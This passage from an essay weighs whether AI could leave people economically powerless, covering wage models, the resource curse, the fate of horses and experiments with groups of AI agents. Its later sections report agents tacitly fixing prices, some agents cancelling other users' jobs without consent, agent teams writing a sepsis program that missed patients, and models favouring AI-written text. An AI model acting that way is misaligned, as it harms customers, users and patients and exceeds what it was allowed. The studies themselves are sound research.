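One way ownership could fail is that machines, or the people commanding them, might ignore it. Property rights need somebody to enforce them, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered the possibility that people would become too weak to defend theirs. Alexander hoped the automated companies might set up a rule of law among themselves to protect growth, but was not sure it would cover people.

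The second argument is that people could lose their share of the economy legally. Alexander imagines a rich donor who leaves money to an automated charity for mathematics, which then controls 0.1% of all wealth. That share could grow, though Alexander thought it harmless because people would still own the other 99.9%. If wealth earns 10% a year, people spend half of what they earn, and the charity reinvests everything, the charity would own as much as all of humanity in about 150 years. By then people would also be some 1,500 times richer, so they could have lost much of their influence without being poor. They would struggle to afford the things they needed, such as land, only if those prices had risen even faster.

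### How expensive is kindness?

The Scientific American article applies the same reasoning to countries. It describes two states run by AI, in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One state devotes itself to giving its people every pleasure. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, so it grows stronger and may conquer the first. Eventually the second state might decide to do without people.

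The outcome depends on how the cost of looking after people changes as the economy grows. Suppose each state starts with an output of 100 units a year and invests whatever it doesn't spend on people. Every 10 units invested add 1 unit to the next year's output.

| What the state spends on people | Output after 50 years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11,739 |
| Half its output, however large that becomes | 1,147 |
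| 50 units every year | 5,920 |

A state that gives people half its output falls to about a tenth the size of its ruthless rival, and the gap keeps widening. A state that spends a fixed 50 units on people falls to about half its rival's size and then stays there, because the spending soon becomes a trivial share of its output, less than 1% by year 50. It could later spend far more on people without falling much further behind.

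So generosity would be a severe disadvantage in competition only if people's demands kept pace with growth, or if the struggle was decided early. A country with half its neighbour's wealth could also survive. Many small countries exist beside much larger ones today, protected by allies, nuclear weapons or the difficulty of invading them. The example also assumes that the stronger state would attack and then get rid of people whose upkeep would take almost none of its wealth. Neither assumption follows from its faster growth.

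The article itself suggests that a desire to attack might come from people. Even if AI has no wish to dominate, people do, and they could bring that wish to a partnership with machines. The immediate danger to most people would then come from the few who owned or commanded the AI.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus on these few. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power. A state builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. If AI did the work, schools would stop paying for themselves. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first, then to replace each rank above them, until some boards replace the chief executive too.

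The evidence comes from countries that depend on oil or minerals, where the state already has an income that doesn't depend on its people's work. Such countries often do worse than others, a pattern economists call the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion worth of untapped minerals, yet nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

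But growth varies widely among resource-rich countries. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, accepts that they have grown more slowly on average, but finds the variation more interesting than the average. He writes that for every Nigeria or Venezuela there is a Norway or a Botswana. An OECD study adds Chile, which avoided the resource curse despite its vast copper deposits.

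Drago and Laine discuss a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. Both had been very poor in the 1970s, and the same autocrat had ruled each since then. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, arguing that rulers who feared an uprising, as in Oman, built a welfare state to prevent one.

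Norway did not need that threat. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and its standard of living is among the highest in the world. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that this order matters: most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norad, Norway's development agency, reports that the researcher Paul Stevens joked that the only way to copy Norway is to start with 4.5 million Norwegians. Even in Norway, *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* finds a mild form of the curse. Voters resent having to leave so much of the money in the fund, and this has probably lowered their trust in politicians.

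This record is more encouraging about AI than the name "intelligence curse" suggests. Many of the countries likely to get rich from AI are already democracies, as Norway was, and they have time to decide who will receive the income. Even the bad cases mostly involved neglect. Equatorial Guinea's rulers left their people poor but did not set out to eliminate them, and fewer children died than before.

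Drago and Laine reply that AI would be a stronger curse than oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some reason to develop their people's skills, and they need workers to pump it. Norway gets only about 30% of its state revenue from oil and still needs its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Its example therefore shows that a democracy can handle a large windfall, but not what a democracy would do if it didn't need its citizens at all.

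Qatar and Kuwait come closer to that condition. Foreigners do most of the work there, while citizens live comfortably on oil and gas income. Their comfort shows that people can do well without being economically useful, at least while they belong to the group the state exists to serve. The foreign workers have far fewer rights even though their work is essential, so being useful evidently doesn't guarantee good treatment.

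Control of weapons may matter more than work. Drago and Laine describe how scarce bronze gave power to small elites in chariots. Iron later made it possible to arm many ordinary men, and economic inequality fell. Autonomous drones could reverse that change by letting a ruler fight without an army of citizens. Oman's rulers had to take a revolt seriously because soldiers might have joined it. A government with reliable machines as soldiers would have less to fear, and its people would have to depend on laws and values that it could violate at little risk.

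## Economic models of human work beside machines that can do every job

The intelligence curse would happen only if machines left most people unable to do any work worth paying for. Economists often reply that this can't happen, even if machines do every job better than people. They rely on comparative advantage, a principle the economist David Ricardo set out in 1817 to explain why countries trade. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other output to do that task than others would. Even someone who is worse than everyone else at everything has a comparative advantage in something, because the others have better uses for their time.

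In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) applies comparative advantage to AI. He grants that AI may one day beat people at every task. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can run either an AI doctor, whose appointment is worth $1,000, or an AI engineer, whose work is worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth only $200. Running the AI doctor would mean giving up the $2,000 of engineering. If the AI works as the engineer and the person as the doctor, they produce $2,200 between them, so the person gets the doctor's job even though the AI would be better at it.

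The example works because AI needs computing power, which economists often call compute, and people don't. The world has a limited amount of compute at any time, which limits how much work AI can do.

### How much an employer would pay

Comparative advantage implies that people could find work, but it doesn't determine how much they would earn. Suppose a machine does in one hour what a person does in ten, and costs $2 an hour to hire. No employer would pay the person more than $0.20 an hour, because the machine does the same work for that price. If machine time became so scarce that an hour cost $200, the maximum wage would rise to $20. If people work eight hours a day and need $12 a day to live, the first wage would leave them short, at $1.60 a day, while the second would give them up to $160.

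| Price of a machine hour | Highest hourly wage | Highest daily pay | Enough to live on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.20 | $1.60 | No |
| $15 | $1.50 | $12 | Barely |
| $200 | $20 | $160 | Yes |

The person has a comparative advantage in all three rows. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also argues that people could keep their comparative advantage in a few leftover tasks but earn a fraction of today's wages.

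Smith's reply therefore holds only if machine time stays expensive. If companies can build and run another machine for $2 an hour, they will undercut anyone who charges $200. Smith thinks the difficulty of making chips might prevent this, and he cites Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), a model of what stays scarce when AI makes other things cheap, adds that even a fixed stock of computing power earns its owners a premium only while there is enough demand to use all of it. Otherwise, the owners of idle machines would cut their prices.

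The cause of the scarcity also matters. If chips are the bottleneck, machine time becomes more expensive, but food and heating may not. If energy is the bottleneck, all three become more expensive, and a wage of $160 a day might not cover the cost of living. Smith accepts this, and mentions that growing crops for export is thought to have worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s because distant buyers could pay more than local people. When he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* two years later, he added a preface calling for laws to keep data centres from taking too much land and energy, so his optimism about wages depends partly on politics.

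The simple theory also leaves out the transaction costs of working with people. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Steve Newman's reply to Smith, objects that the theory's simplifying assumptions, including the absence of these costs, break down when AI is very strong. In the example above, an hour of human work saves six minutes of machine time. If a machine had to spend three minutes explaining the task and checking the result, the most an employer would pay for that hour would fall by half. At six minutes it would be zero, however scarce machine time was. *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, by Benzell and Fradkin, discusses the familiar comparison between people beside a superintelligence and ants beside people. In theory people could gain by trading with ants, since ants would free up some human time, but in practice nobody can tell an ant what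 to do.

### Restrepo's economy without essential workers

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what happens to wages in the long run under two main assumptions. The first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, by which he means that people know how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. This includes physical work, which computers do by controlling machines, and work that seems to need a human touch, such as therapy, though a convincing substitute may take a great deal of computing. The second is that computing power keeps growing without limit.

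Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth. If the amount of it stays fixed while the economy grows, its value rises without limit. His possible examples include producing energy, feeding people, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Supplementary work is valuable, but the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support and judicial work as examples, and thinks his own profession, academic economics, may also belong there.

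Restrepo explains why people would not keep any of the bottleneck work for themselves, although Ricardo's principle seems to suggest they would. If people grew all the food and machines did everything else, more computing power would increase the output of everything except food, so food would become extremely valuable. Eventually it would become profitable to move some machines into farming. The same would happen with every other essential task, until machines did at least part of each one. People could then work alongside the machines or do supplementary jobs.

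In the simplest version, where all work is essential, output in the long run is

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output from each unit. People have become a small addition to the supply of computing power. Their wages equal the value of the computing power they save, which is the ceiling from the earlier example, with *A* as the price of a machine hour. People who do supplementary work earn less than this ceiling, because at a higher wage it would pay to automate them.

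As *Q* grows, labour's share of income, *H*/(*Q* + *H*), falls towards zero. If *H* is 100, the share is 50% when *Q* is 100 and 1% when *Q* is 9,900. In this economy, labour's share is also the fraction of output that would be lost if everyone stopped working. When the share is 1%, a general strike would reduce output by 1%, which is the sense in which Restrepo thinks people would not be missed. A general strike today would reduce output by far more than labour's share, because it would stop nearly everything.

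The fall could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10²¹. On those figures, computing power would have to grow by a factor of 80,000 to 8 million to match 8 billion brains. It grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and at that pace, matching them would take roughly 45 to 60 years. Growth has since sped up, and an AI may need far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job, so it could take much less time.

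Restrepo's model partly supports Smith's argument about abundance. Some readers told Smith that computing power would become too cheap for comparative advantage to matter. He replied that a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for AI, so the cost of diverting it to minor tasks would rise without limit. In Restrepo's basic model, the price of computing power never reaches zero, but it settles at *A* instead of rising forever, and wages level off with it.

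Wages could keep rising if AI also did scientific research, a case Restrepo considers in an extension of his model. Better technology would make each unit of computing power more productive and raise human workers' wages in the same proportion. For example, if computing power grew by 10% a year, technology might improve by 5% and output grow by 15%. By Restrepo's formula, production workers' wages would then rise by 5% a year, while their share of income fell toward zero.

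Restrepo also finds that total wages would never fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce things the old way and earn their old wages. But this holds only for workers as a group. If the speed of automation depends on progress in software, a worker's pay drops suddenly when machines take over their last unautomated task, while others whose skills are still scarce may briefly earn very high wages. The result also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources, but a zone without AI would still need land.

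### Work that machines might not take over

Restrepo's conclusion depends on machines being able to do every essential task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) relaxes this assumption. Moravec's paradox is that machines often struggle with physical skills that come easily to a small child, while doing well at things adults find hard. In this version, people stay essential if even one bottleneck task in the physical world is impossible to automate. By the definition of a bottleneck, the value of that task would rise without limit as the economy grew, so the last people able to repair power lines might be very rich. If computing power eventually stops growing, people stay essential even if the task is merely too expensive to automate.

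Another kind of work that might be left to people is checking what machines have done. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the real limit on growth will be the cost of human verification, and so people "will indeed be missed". They would decide what AI should aim for, verify its work and accept liability when it failed. Restrepo's first assumption rules this out, because he supposes that machines can do every kind of work, including verification. Whether they can verify work depends partly on alignment. A company could have one AI check another, but the check would be of little use if both had the same hidden fault.

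Verification would protect people less well in the superorganism scenario than in an ordinary economy, where customers and courts want to know whether a product does what people wanted. A system that didn't serve people would still have to check that its power stations worked, but it wouldn't need to check whether people were satisfied.

### Wages below subsistence

Matthew Barnett starts from land, which Restrepo leaves out. In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, he treats AGIs as extra workers who share a fixed amount of land with everyone else. Wages in a competitive market equal what one more worker adds to output, and each extra worker adds less when there is less land per worker.

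One possible formula for output is *A* × *L*⁰·⁶ × *K*⁰·³ × *W*⁰·¹, where *L* is human and machine labour combined, *K* is equipment and buildings, *W* is land, and *A* now stands for the level of technology. If labour and equipment both grow a thousandfold on the same land, wages fall by half. If labour grows a thousandfold and equipment doesn't grow, wages fall by 94%.

Barnett worries about the second case in the near future. The world's computing power doubles every few years, but doubling the American railway network would be a huge project, so AIs could multiply much faster than the things they need to work with. However, AIs could also speed up construction and research. In the first case, technology would only have to become twice as productive to cancel the whole loss. Barnett therefore thinks wages might rise for many years after AGI.

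He doesn't expect this to last, because technology can't improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1% a year would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, and the observable universe contains far fewer atoms than that. Once progress stopped, more AIs would mean lower wages. When all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the survivors become more valuable. With AIs, the lower limit on wages would instead be the cost of running an AI, which could be less than the cost of feeding a person.

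Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. His reasoning is more convincing for the distant future than for these dates. He says technology is still far from its physical limits, so a wage crash within 20 years would have to come mainly from a shortage of equipment, which AIs would be working to relieve.

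### Wages before machines can do everything

Newer models show that pay need not fall when labour's share of income does. Autor and Kausik (2026) prove in *Resolving the automation paradox* that, in a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, wages are highest at a particular labour share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. In a simple case with 100 units of capital per worker, output per worker is 100 raised to the power of capital's share.

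| Labour's share | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.3 | 3.8 |
| 40% | 15.8 | 6.3 |
| 20% | 39.8 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 63.1 | 6.3 |
| 1% | 95.5 | 1.0 |

In this model, automation that cuts labour's share from 60% to 20% doubles wages, because output rises faster than the share falls. Automation beyond that point lowers wages. More capital per worker would lower the labour share at which wages start to fall, so an economy that keeps investing can automate more before that happens.

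*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds two turning points using a different measure, the elasticity of substitution between human labour and AI. If the elasticity is 2, a 1% rise in the cost of human labour relative to AI leads employers to use about 2% less of it relative to AI. Labour's share of income begins to fall once the elasticity passes 1, but wages fall only once it passes about 3. Between those points, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of total income. An AI that could do any job exactly as a person would is a perfect substitute, so the elasticity is infinite, beyond both turning points. Rising wages during partial automation are therefore weak evidence about what will happen to wages once automation is complete.

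*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, models the economy only to 2030. It compares scenarios of modest, substantial and extreme change, in which AI takes over cognitive work while displaced workers search for other jobs. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and hardly affects unemployment. According to the website The State of AI, the paper's technical report also contains a more lopsided result, in which capital owners' income is 81.4% higher than it would otherwise have been and they receive nearly all the gains from the boom.

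### What happened to horses

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that people would lose their importance to production, as horses had. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), point out that horses once seemed safe from replacement. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as railways replaced stagecoaches. Horses still had plenty of work until the internal combustion engine could do their pulling. Likewise, two centuries of rising human wages don't prove that wages will keep rising.

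The number of horses and mules in the United States fell 88%, from 26.5 million in 1915 to 3.1 million in 1960, according to figures in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007). *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, attributes much of the decline to tractors, which worked faster and in one study cut some operating costs by up to half. By 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still used horses or mules worked them for fewer than ten days a year. About 40% of the animals that disappeared from farms from 1948 to 1958 were slaughtered to feed other animals, mostly dogs and cats.

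Horses could still pull a plough in 1956, and presumably had a comparative advantage in something. Smith argues that they disappeared because they competed with more profitable uses of scarce resources, mainly city land and the time of the people who looked after them. A horse's work was no longer worth what it cost to keep the horse. In the wage-ceiling example, a person's work would likewise be worth less than their living costs whenever a machine hour cost less than $15.

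Horse numbers later recovered because people enjoy horses. The American Horse Council Foundation's *2023 Economic Impact Study of the Maryland Horse Industry* (2024) describes horses as having moved from a "production-based to a consumer-based role". An industry survey that Kilby reports put the total at 9.2 million in 2003. Of these, USEF, the American equestrian federation, lists 3.9 million as kept for recreation, 2.7 million for showing and 0.8 million for racing. The exact size of the recovery is uncertain because government counts leave out many horses kept away from farms. The American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* gives a lower total of 6.65 million for 2023, about a quarter of the peak.

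The number of horses now depends on how many their owners want and can afford. Some people might find a similar role, since customers may prefer a human actor or nurse. But *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that no economic law guarantees enough of these jobs for everyone who wants one.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee think people will fare better than horses because people can own capital, vote and revolt. Unlike horses, people are also the consumers for whom the economy produces, but this protects them only while they have money from wages, property, gifts or the state. If wages disappear, the other sources have to replace them.

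### Income without work

People can have an income without taking part in production. The citizens of Qatar and Kuwait live well while doing little of the work, whereas the person earning $1.60 a day in the earlier example has a job but can't afford to eat. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, since people can also live on investments and other income. They have an interest in this conclusion because their company, Mechanize, works on automating jobs, but it is consistent with Barnett's forecast about wages, since he never argued that people would starve.

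Most people don't own enough to live this way. At a return of 5% a year, an income of $12 a day requires about $88,000 of capital per person. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned almost nothing, generally little more than 5% of total wealth. An AI boom might raise returns, but that would do little for people who own almost nothing.

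Governments could spread ownership more widely. Alaska puts part of its oil revenue into a fund that pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,884 in 2014. Voters approved the fund's creation by two to one. Restrepo suggests that governments could treat computing power as a public resource, like land, and share the returns. If labour's share of income fell towards zero, a modest tax on capital could pay people more than they now earn, because the economy would be much larger.

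All these proposals assume that people, or their governments, own the machines. One of Smith's worries is that AI will come to own its own means of production, and a self-sustaining superorganism would be an extreme case. Restrepo's model implies that people might cope even then, because his guarantee covers wages alone and so holds even if people receive none of the income from computing power. Where land is also scarce, he finds that wages and rents combined would still be higher than before AGI, so people as a group would be no poorer if they owned the land. People without land could still go hungry, and landowners would be safe only as long as the machines kept paying them rent.

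## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Economic models represent AI as a stock of computing power and don't address whether the agents running on it would act together. Researchers have started to test this by giving groups of agents a common task or placing them in a shared market and recording whether they coordinate. Most of the results concern the cohesion step, and a few suggest how AI systems might treat people.

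### Agreeing on a name

Groups of language models can settle on a shared convention without anyone organising it. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) showed this in an early experiment with four models that are now several generations old. In each trial, 24 copies of one model played a game in random pairs. Each agent picked a letter from a list of ten. If the two letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. The agents remembered only their last five games, and their instructions didn't mention that they belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models, a single letter had become dominant by about the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agreed about as quickly.

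In a version with two letters, agents repeated their letter 99% of the time after a match and switched to the other letter 97% of the time after a mismatch. A letter that became slightly more common therefore matched more often, and more agents switched to it.

The groups also favoured particular letters, even when agents tested alone had shown no preference. Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a rival letter. Enough of these could convert the other agents, but the share of the group needed varied from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter.

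Agreement was easy because both players gained from matching and neither had a reason to hold out. Drivers agree on which side of the road to use for the same reason, without becoming one organism. The experiment is better evidence for Schneider's megasystem control problem, since nobody could have predicted a group's choice by testing its members one at a time. It also suggests that someone who controlled a few agents could sometimes change the behaviour of many.

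### Fixing prices without talking

Cooperation between competing sellers is stronger evidence, because each seller can gain by undercutting the others. In a 2024 experiment by Fish and colleagues, pairs of GPT-4 agents told to maximise profit kept prices above the competitive level without communicating. The newest replication, *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), used four sellers and the cheapest versions of four models: Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek.

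In Lee's market, each unit costs 1.00 to supply. If every seller looked after only itself, the price would settle at about 1.33, whereas a monopolist would charge 2.05. When all four sellers charge 2.05, each earns 0.20 per period. If one cuts its price to 1.50, it earns 0.34 and the other three earn 0.08 each. The agents saw the last 20 rounds of prices but could not talk to each other. Lee tried 11 combinations of models and ran each one 20 times for 200 periods.

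Lee measured what share of the extra profit available to a monopoly the sellers captured. When all four used the same model, Claude sellers captured 79% of it, Gemini sellers 72%, DeepSeek sellers 24% and GPT sellers none. The GPT sellers got none because their prices mostly drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away, not because they were competing. Four of the 20 Gemini markets had a similar problem. Prices there froze at 3.00, the price Gemini always opened with, and each seller earned less than half of what it would have made by competing. The agents described this as a stable, cooperative arrangement.

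With one seller from each company, the average fell to 2%, compared with 40% across the single-model markets, though the difference could be due to chance given how many mixtures Lee compared. Mixing models didn't always lower prices, since two Gemini and two Claude sellers together captured 92%.

The number of sellers also matters. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar market with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to care about long-run profit.

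| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less market data | 7% |

How a company sets up its agent can also decide the outcome. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that competing agents kept prices high when they set one price per round after seeing their rivals' past prices. Agents that worked from summaries and revised their plans only every 25 periods drifted towards the competitive price.

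A cartel is a limited kind of cohesion, because its members cooperate at their customers' expense but still compete over the proceeds. In Lee's mixed markets, the Gemini sellers did most to hold prices up, while Claude and DeepSeek sellers charged slightly less and earned more. Cooperation also weakened as the number of sellers rose from three to five, which makes it a poor model for a world with millions of sellers. Agents that could talk or sign contracts might sustain cooperation in larger groups, as human cartels sometimes do.

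### Cooperation over generations

Hendrycks expects selection to favour selfish AIs, and Vallinder and Hughes's *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) tested something close to this. Each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. In every round, agents meet in pairs and one of them, the donor, gives up as many units as it likes. The other receives double that amount. Two agents that each give 4 units both end up 4 units ahead, but an agent that gives nothing while its partner gives 4 gains 8. The better-scoring half of the group survives to the next generation, and new agents devise their strategies after hearing advice from the survivors. Donors also get information about the recipient's reputation, so they can refuse to give to agents that have given little.

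Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those built on GPT-4o, and did not rise reliably among those built on Gemini 1.5. All three models faced the same selection, so selection alone can't explain the difference. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) also points out that the design can't distinguish evolution from a model making its strategies a little more generous each time it rewrites them, regardless of which agents survive. A comparison group without selection would separate the two explanations.

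### Teams with a common goal

Agents that share a goal can divide up work without a manager. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes four agents that finished the video game together. Their instructions let them decide how to divide the work. One gathered food and supplies, another made tools and found the fortress, and the other two solved different parts of the route to the final dragon. When one agent found a quirk in how the game's software handled crafting, it warned the rest, and all four used the fix, in a total of 655 programs.

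This looks a little like the division of labour in an ant colony, except that an agent that gathers food can later switch to making tools, whereas a fire ant worker can never become a queen.

Adding agents does not always improve results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, six sets of tasks and three families of models, and found that teams did better when their way of coordinating suited the task and worse when it did not. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, summarise one of these losses as lower accuracy on tasks whose steps must happen in order. In web development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that extra agents made a small team more efficient at first, but beyond a certain size each new agent helped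 less while the total computing bill kept rising.

None of this sets a firm limit on team size. A very large number of agents working together produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Mathematics may suit large teams unusually well, because agents can try many approaches at once and check the results. For other work, coordination overhead gives companies a reason to keep teams small.

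### When safety is nobody's job

If Shulman is right about copies, then copies of one model with one goal should be the most likely to act as a cohesive group. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found that such copies can still do much worse together than alone. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, using five Claude models in turn.

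In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient.

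Teams made less safe choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the two weaker models. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in this task, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted these results from how a model behaved alone or in one kind of team.

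Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Psychologists first studied it in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency. The teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, noticed less often that it was missing patients, and were less likely to fix the problem when they noticed. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task and less of it in the news task.

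Several obvious remedies did not work reliably, including having agents review one another's work and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped only with some models. The best remedy was to have the manager write down what the whole system had to do to be safe and put one programmer in charge of safety, with the power to change any file. This combination usually brought teams back to about the level of a single agent.

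So agents running identical software don't necessarily form a cohesive team, just as cells with identical genes don't necessarily form a body. But the remedy took little effort, and anyone who wants more cohesive teams can use it. The failures of today's teams are therefore weak evidence that AI systems will stay disorganised.

The sepsis result is also relevant to displacement. Single agents and teams had the same instruction to limit costs, but the teams' programs missed more patients, largely because each programmer focused on its own part of the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues) and Critch both describe people being harmed in this way on a much larger scale, by systems in which no part is hostile.

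### Agents with different owners

Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that work for different people and have to share something. They compared a single agent serving everyone with teams in which each person had their own agent, across 77 scenarios and five recent models. The separate agents did worse overall in every environment tested.

In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30% if they could message one another and 7% if they couldn't. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Agents built on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, whereas Opus 5 never did. *Groups of AI agents underuse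 resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports that groups also waste a shared resource by leaving part of it unused.

Another environment was a simulated clinic with a full calendar, where 17 to 52 agents each acted for one caller. An urgent patient could be seen only if an agent moved someone else's routine appointment. When the medical facts arrived over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70% of cases and a single agent in 85%. In most of the teams' failures, at least one agent had all the facts by the end but still had not booked the patient. Opus 5 agents often preferred a later date to moving another patient's appointment. Better instructions, including one to finish the booking before ending the call, raised the teams' success rate across all the clinic scenarios from about 71% to 95%. A single agent without those instructions succeeded in 84%.

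When agents placed group orders and bookings, they often paid before reading their messages. Paliskara and colleagues repeated runs in which Opus 5 teams had ignored a user's request, adding a check that blocked payment until the agent had read all its messages. The teams then honoured the request 73% of the time, compared with 46% when the runs were repeated without the check. Agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of the Claude teams' runs.

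These agents showed no tendency to merge. But the results give people who share a budget or a calendar a practical reason to hand it to one agent, which would increase cohesion even if no agent wanted to merge. People will have less reason to do this if better rules can make separate agents work just as well, as they did in the clinic.

### Do AI systems favour one another?

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models favour items described by AI. They gave five models, all now old, pairs of descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a language model. The models had to recommend one item from each pair without being told who had written which description. Some models tend to pick whichever option comes first, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders. The table shows how often the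 models chose the item described by GPT-4.

| | Chosen by people | Chosen by language models |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

The comparison with people matters because GPT-4 might simply write better. For papers and films, people also preferred its text, but less strongly than the AI models did. Only 13 people took part, so the human figures are rough. Critics also questioned the choice of texts. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reply to Yu et al* that the human product descriptions and abstracts were typically written by experts.

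*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed almost 22,000 of the choices and found that the models shared a taste for AI prose, whichever company's model had written it. If AIs favoured their own kind as relatives do, each model should prefer its own writing most, but there was little sign of this. Models chose their own text only about 2 percentage points more often than their general tastes predicted, a difference small enough to be chance.

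A newer study, *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), found some favouritism between models in hiring. It had 11 models write cover letters for 500 candidate-job pairs, and nine of those models score them. Some models scored their own letters higher, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed essentially no such preference. In the worst case, about two of 25 strong candidates lost out to weaker ones because of which model had written their letters. Pagan and colleagues traced most of the favouritism to style, such as how readable a letter was and how closely it matched the job advertisement. When the evaluators also saw a CV, the largest average advantage for any writing model fell from 0.45 points to 0.12 on a ten-point scale.

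All of these letters came from AI, so they can't show a bias against people. Laurito's experiment found a bias against human prose rather than against people themselves, so a person can avoid it by having a model write the text. Laurito and colleagues call the cost of doing so a "gate tax". They also describe a more speculative future in which AI agents do much of the buying and selling, and their preference for AI prose gradually pushes people to the margins of the economy. That would speed up the trade between automated companies that Critch describes. Pagan's result suggests this preference would matter less where buyers have good information about price and quality. Neither experiment tests whether an AI would sacrifice people's interests for another AI.

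### How far small groups can stand in for a global one

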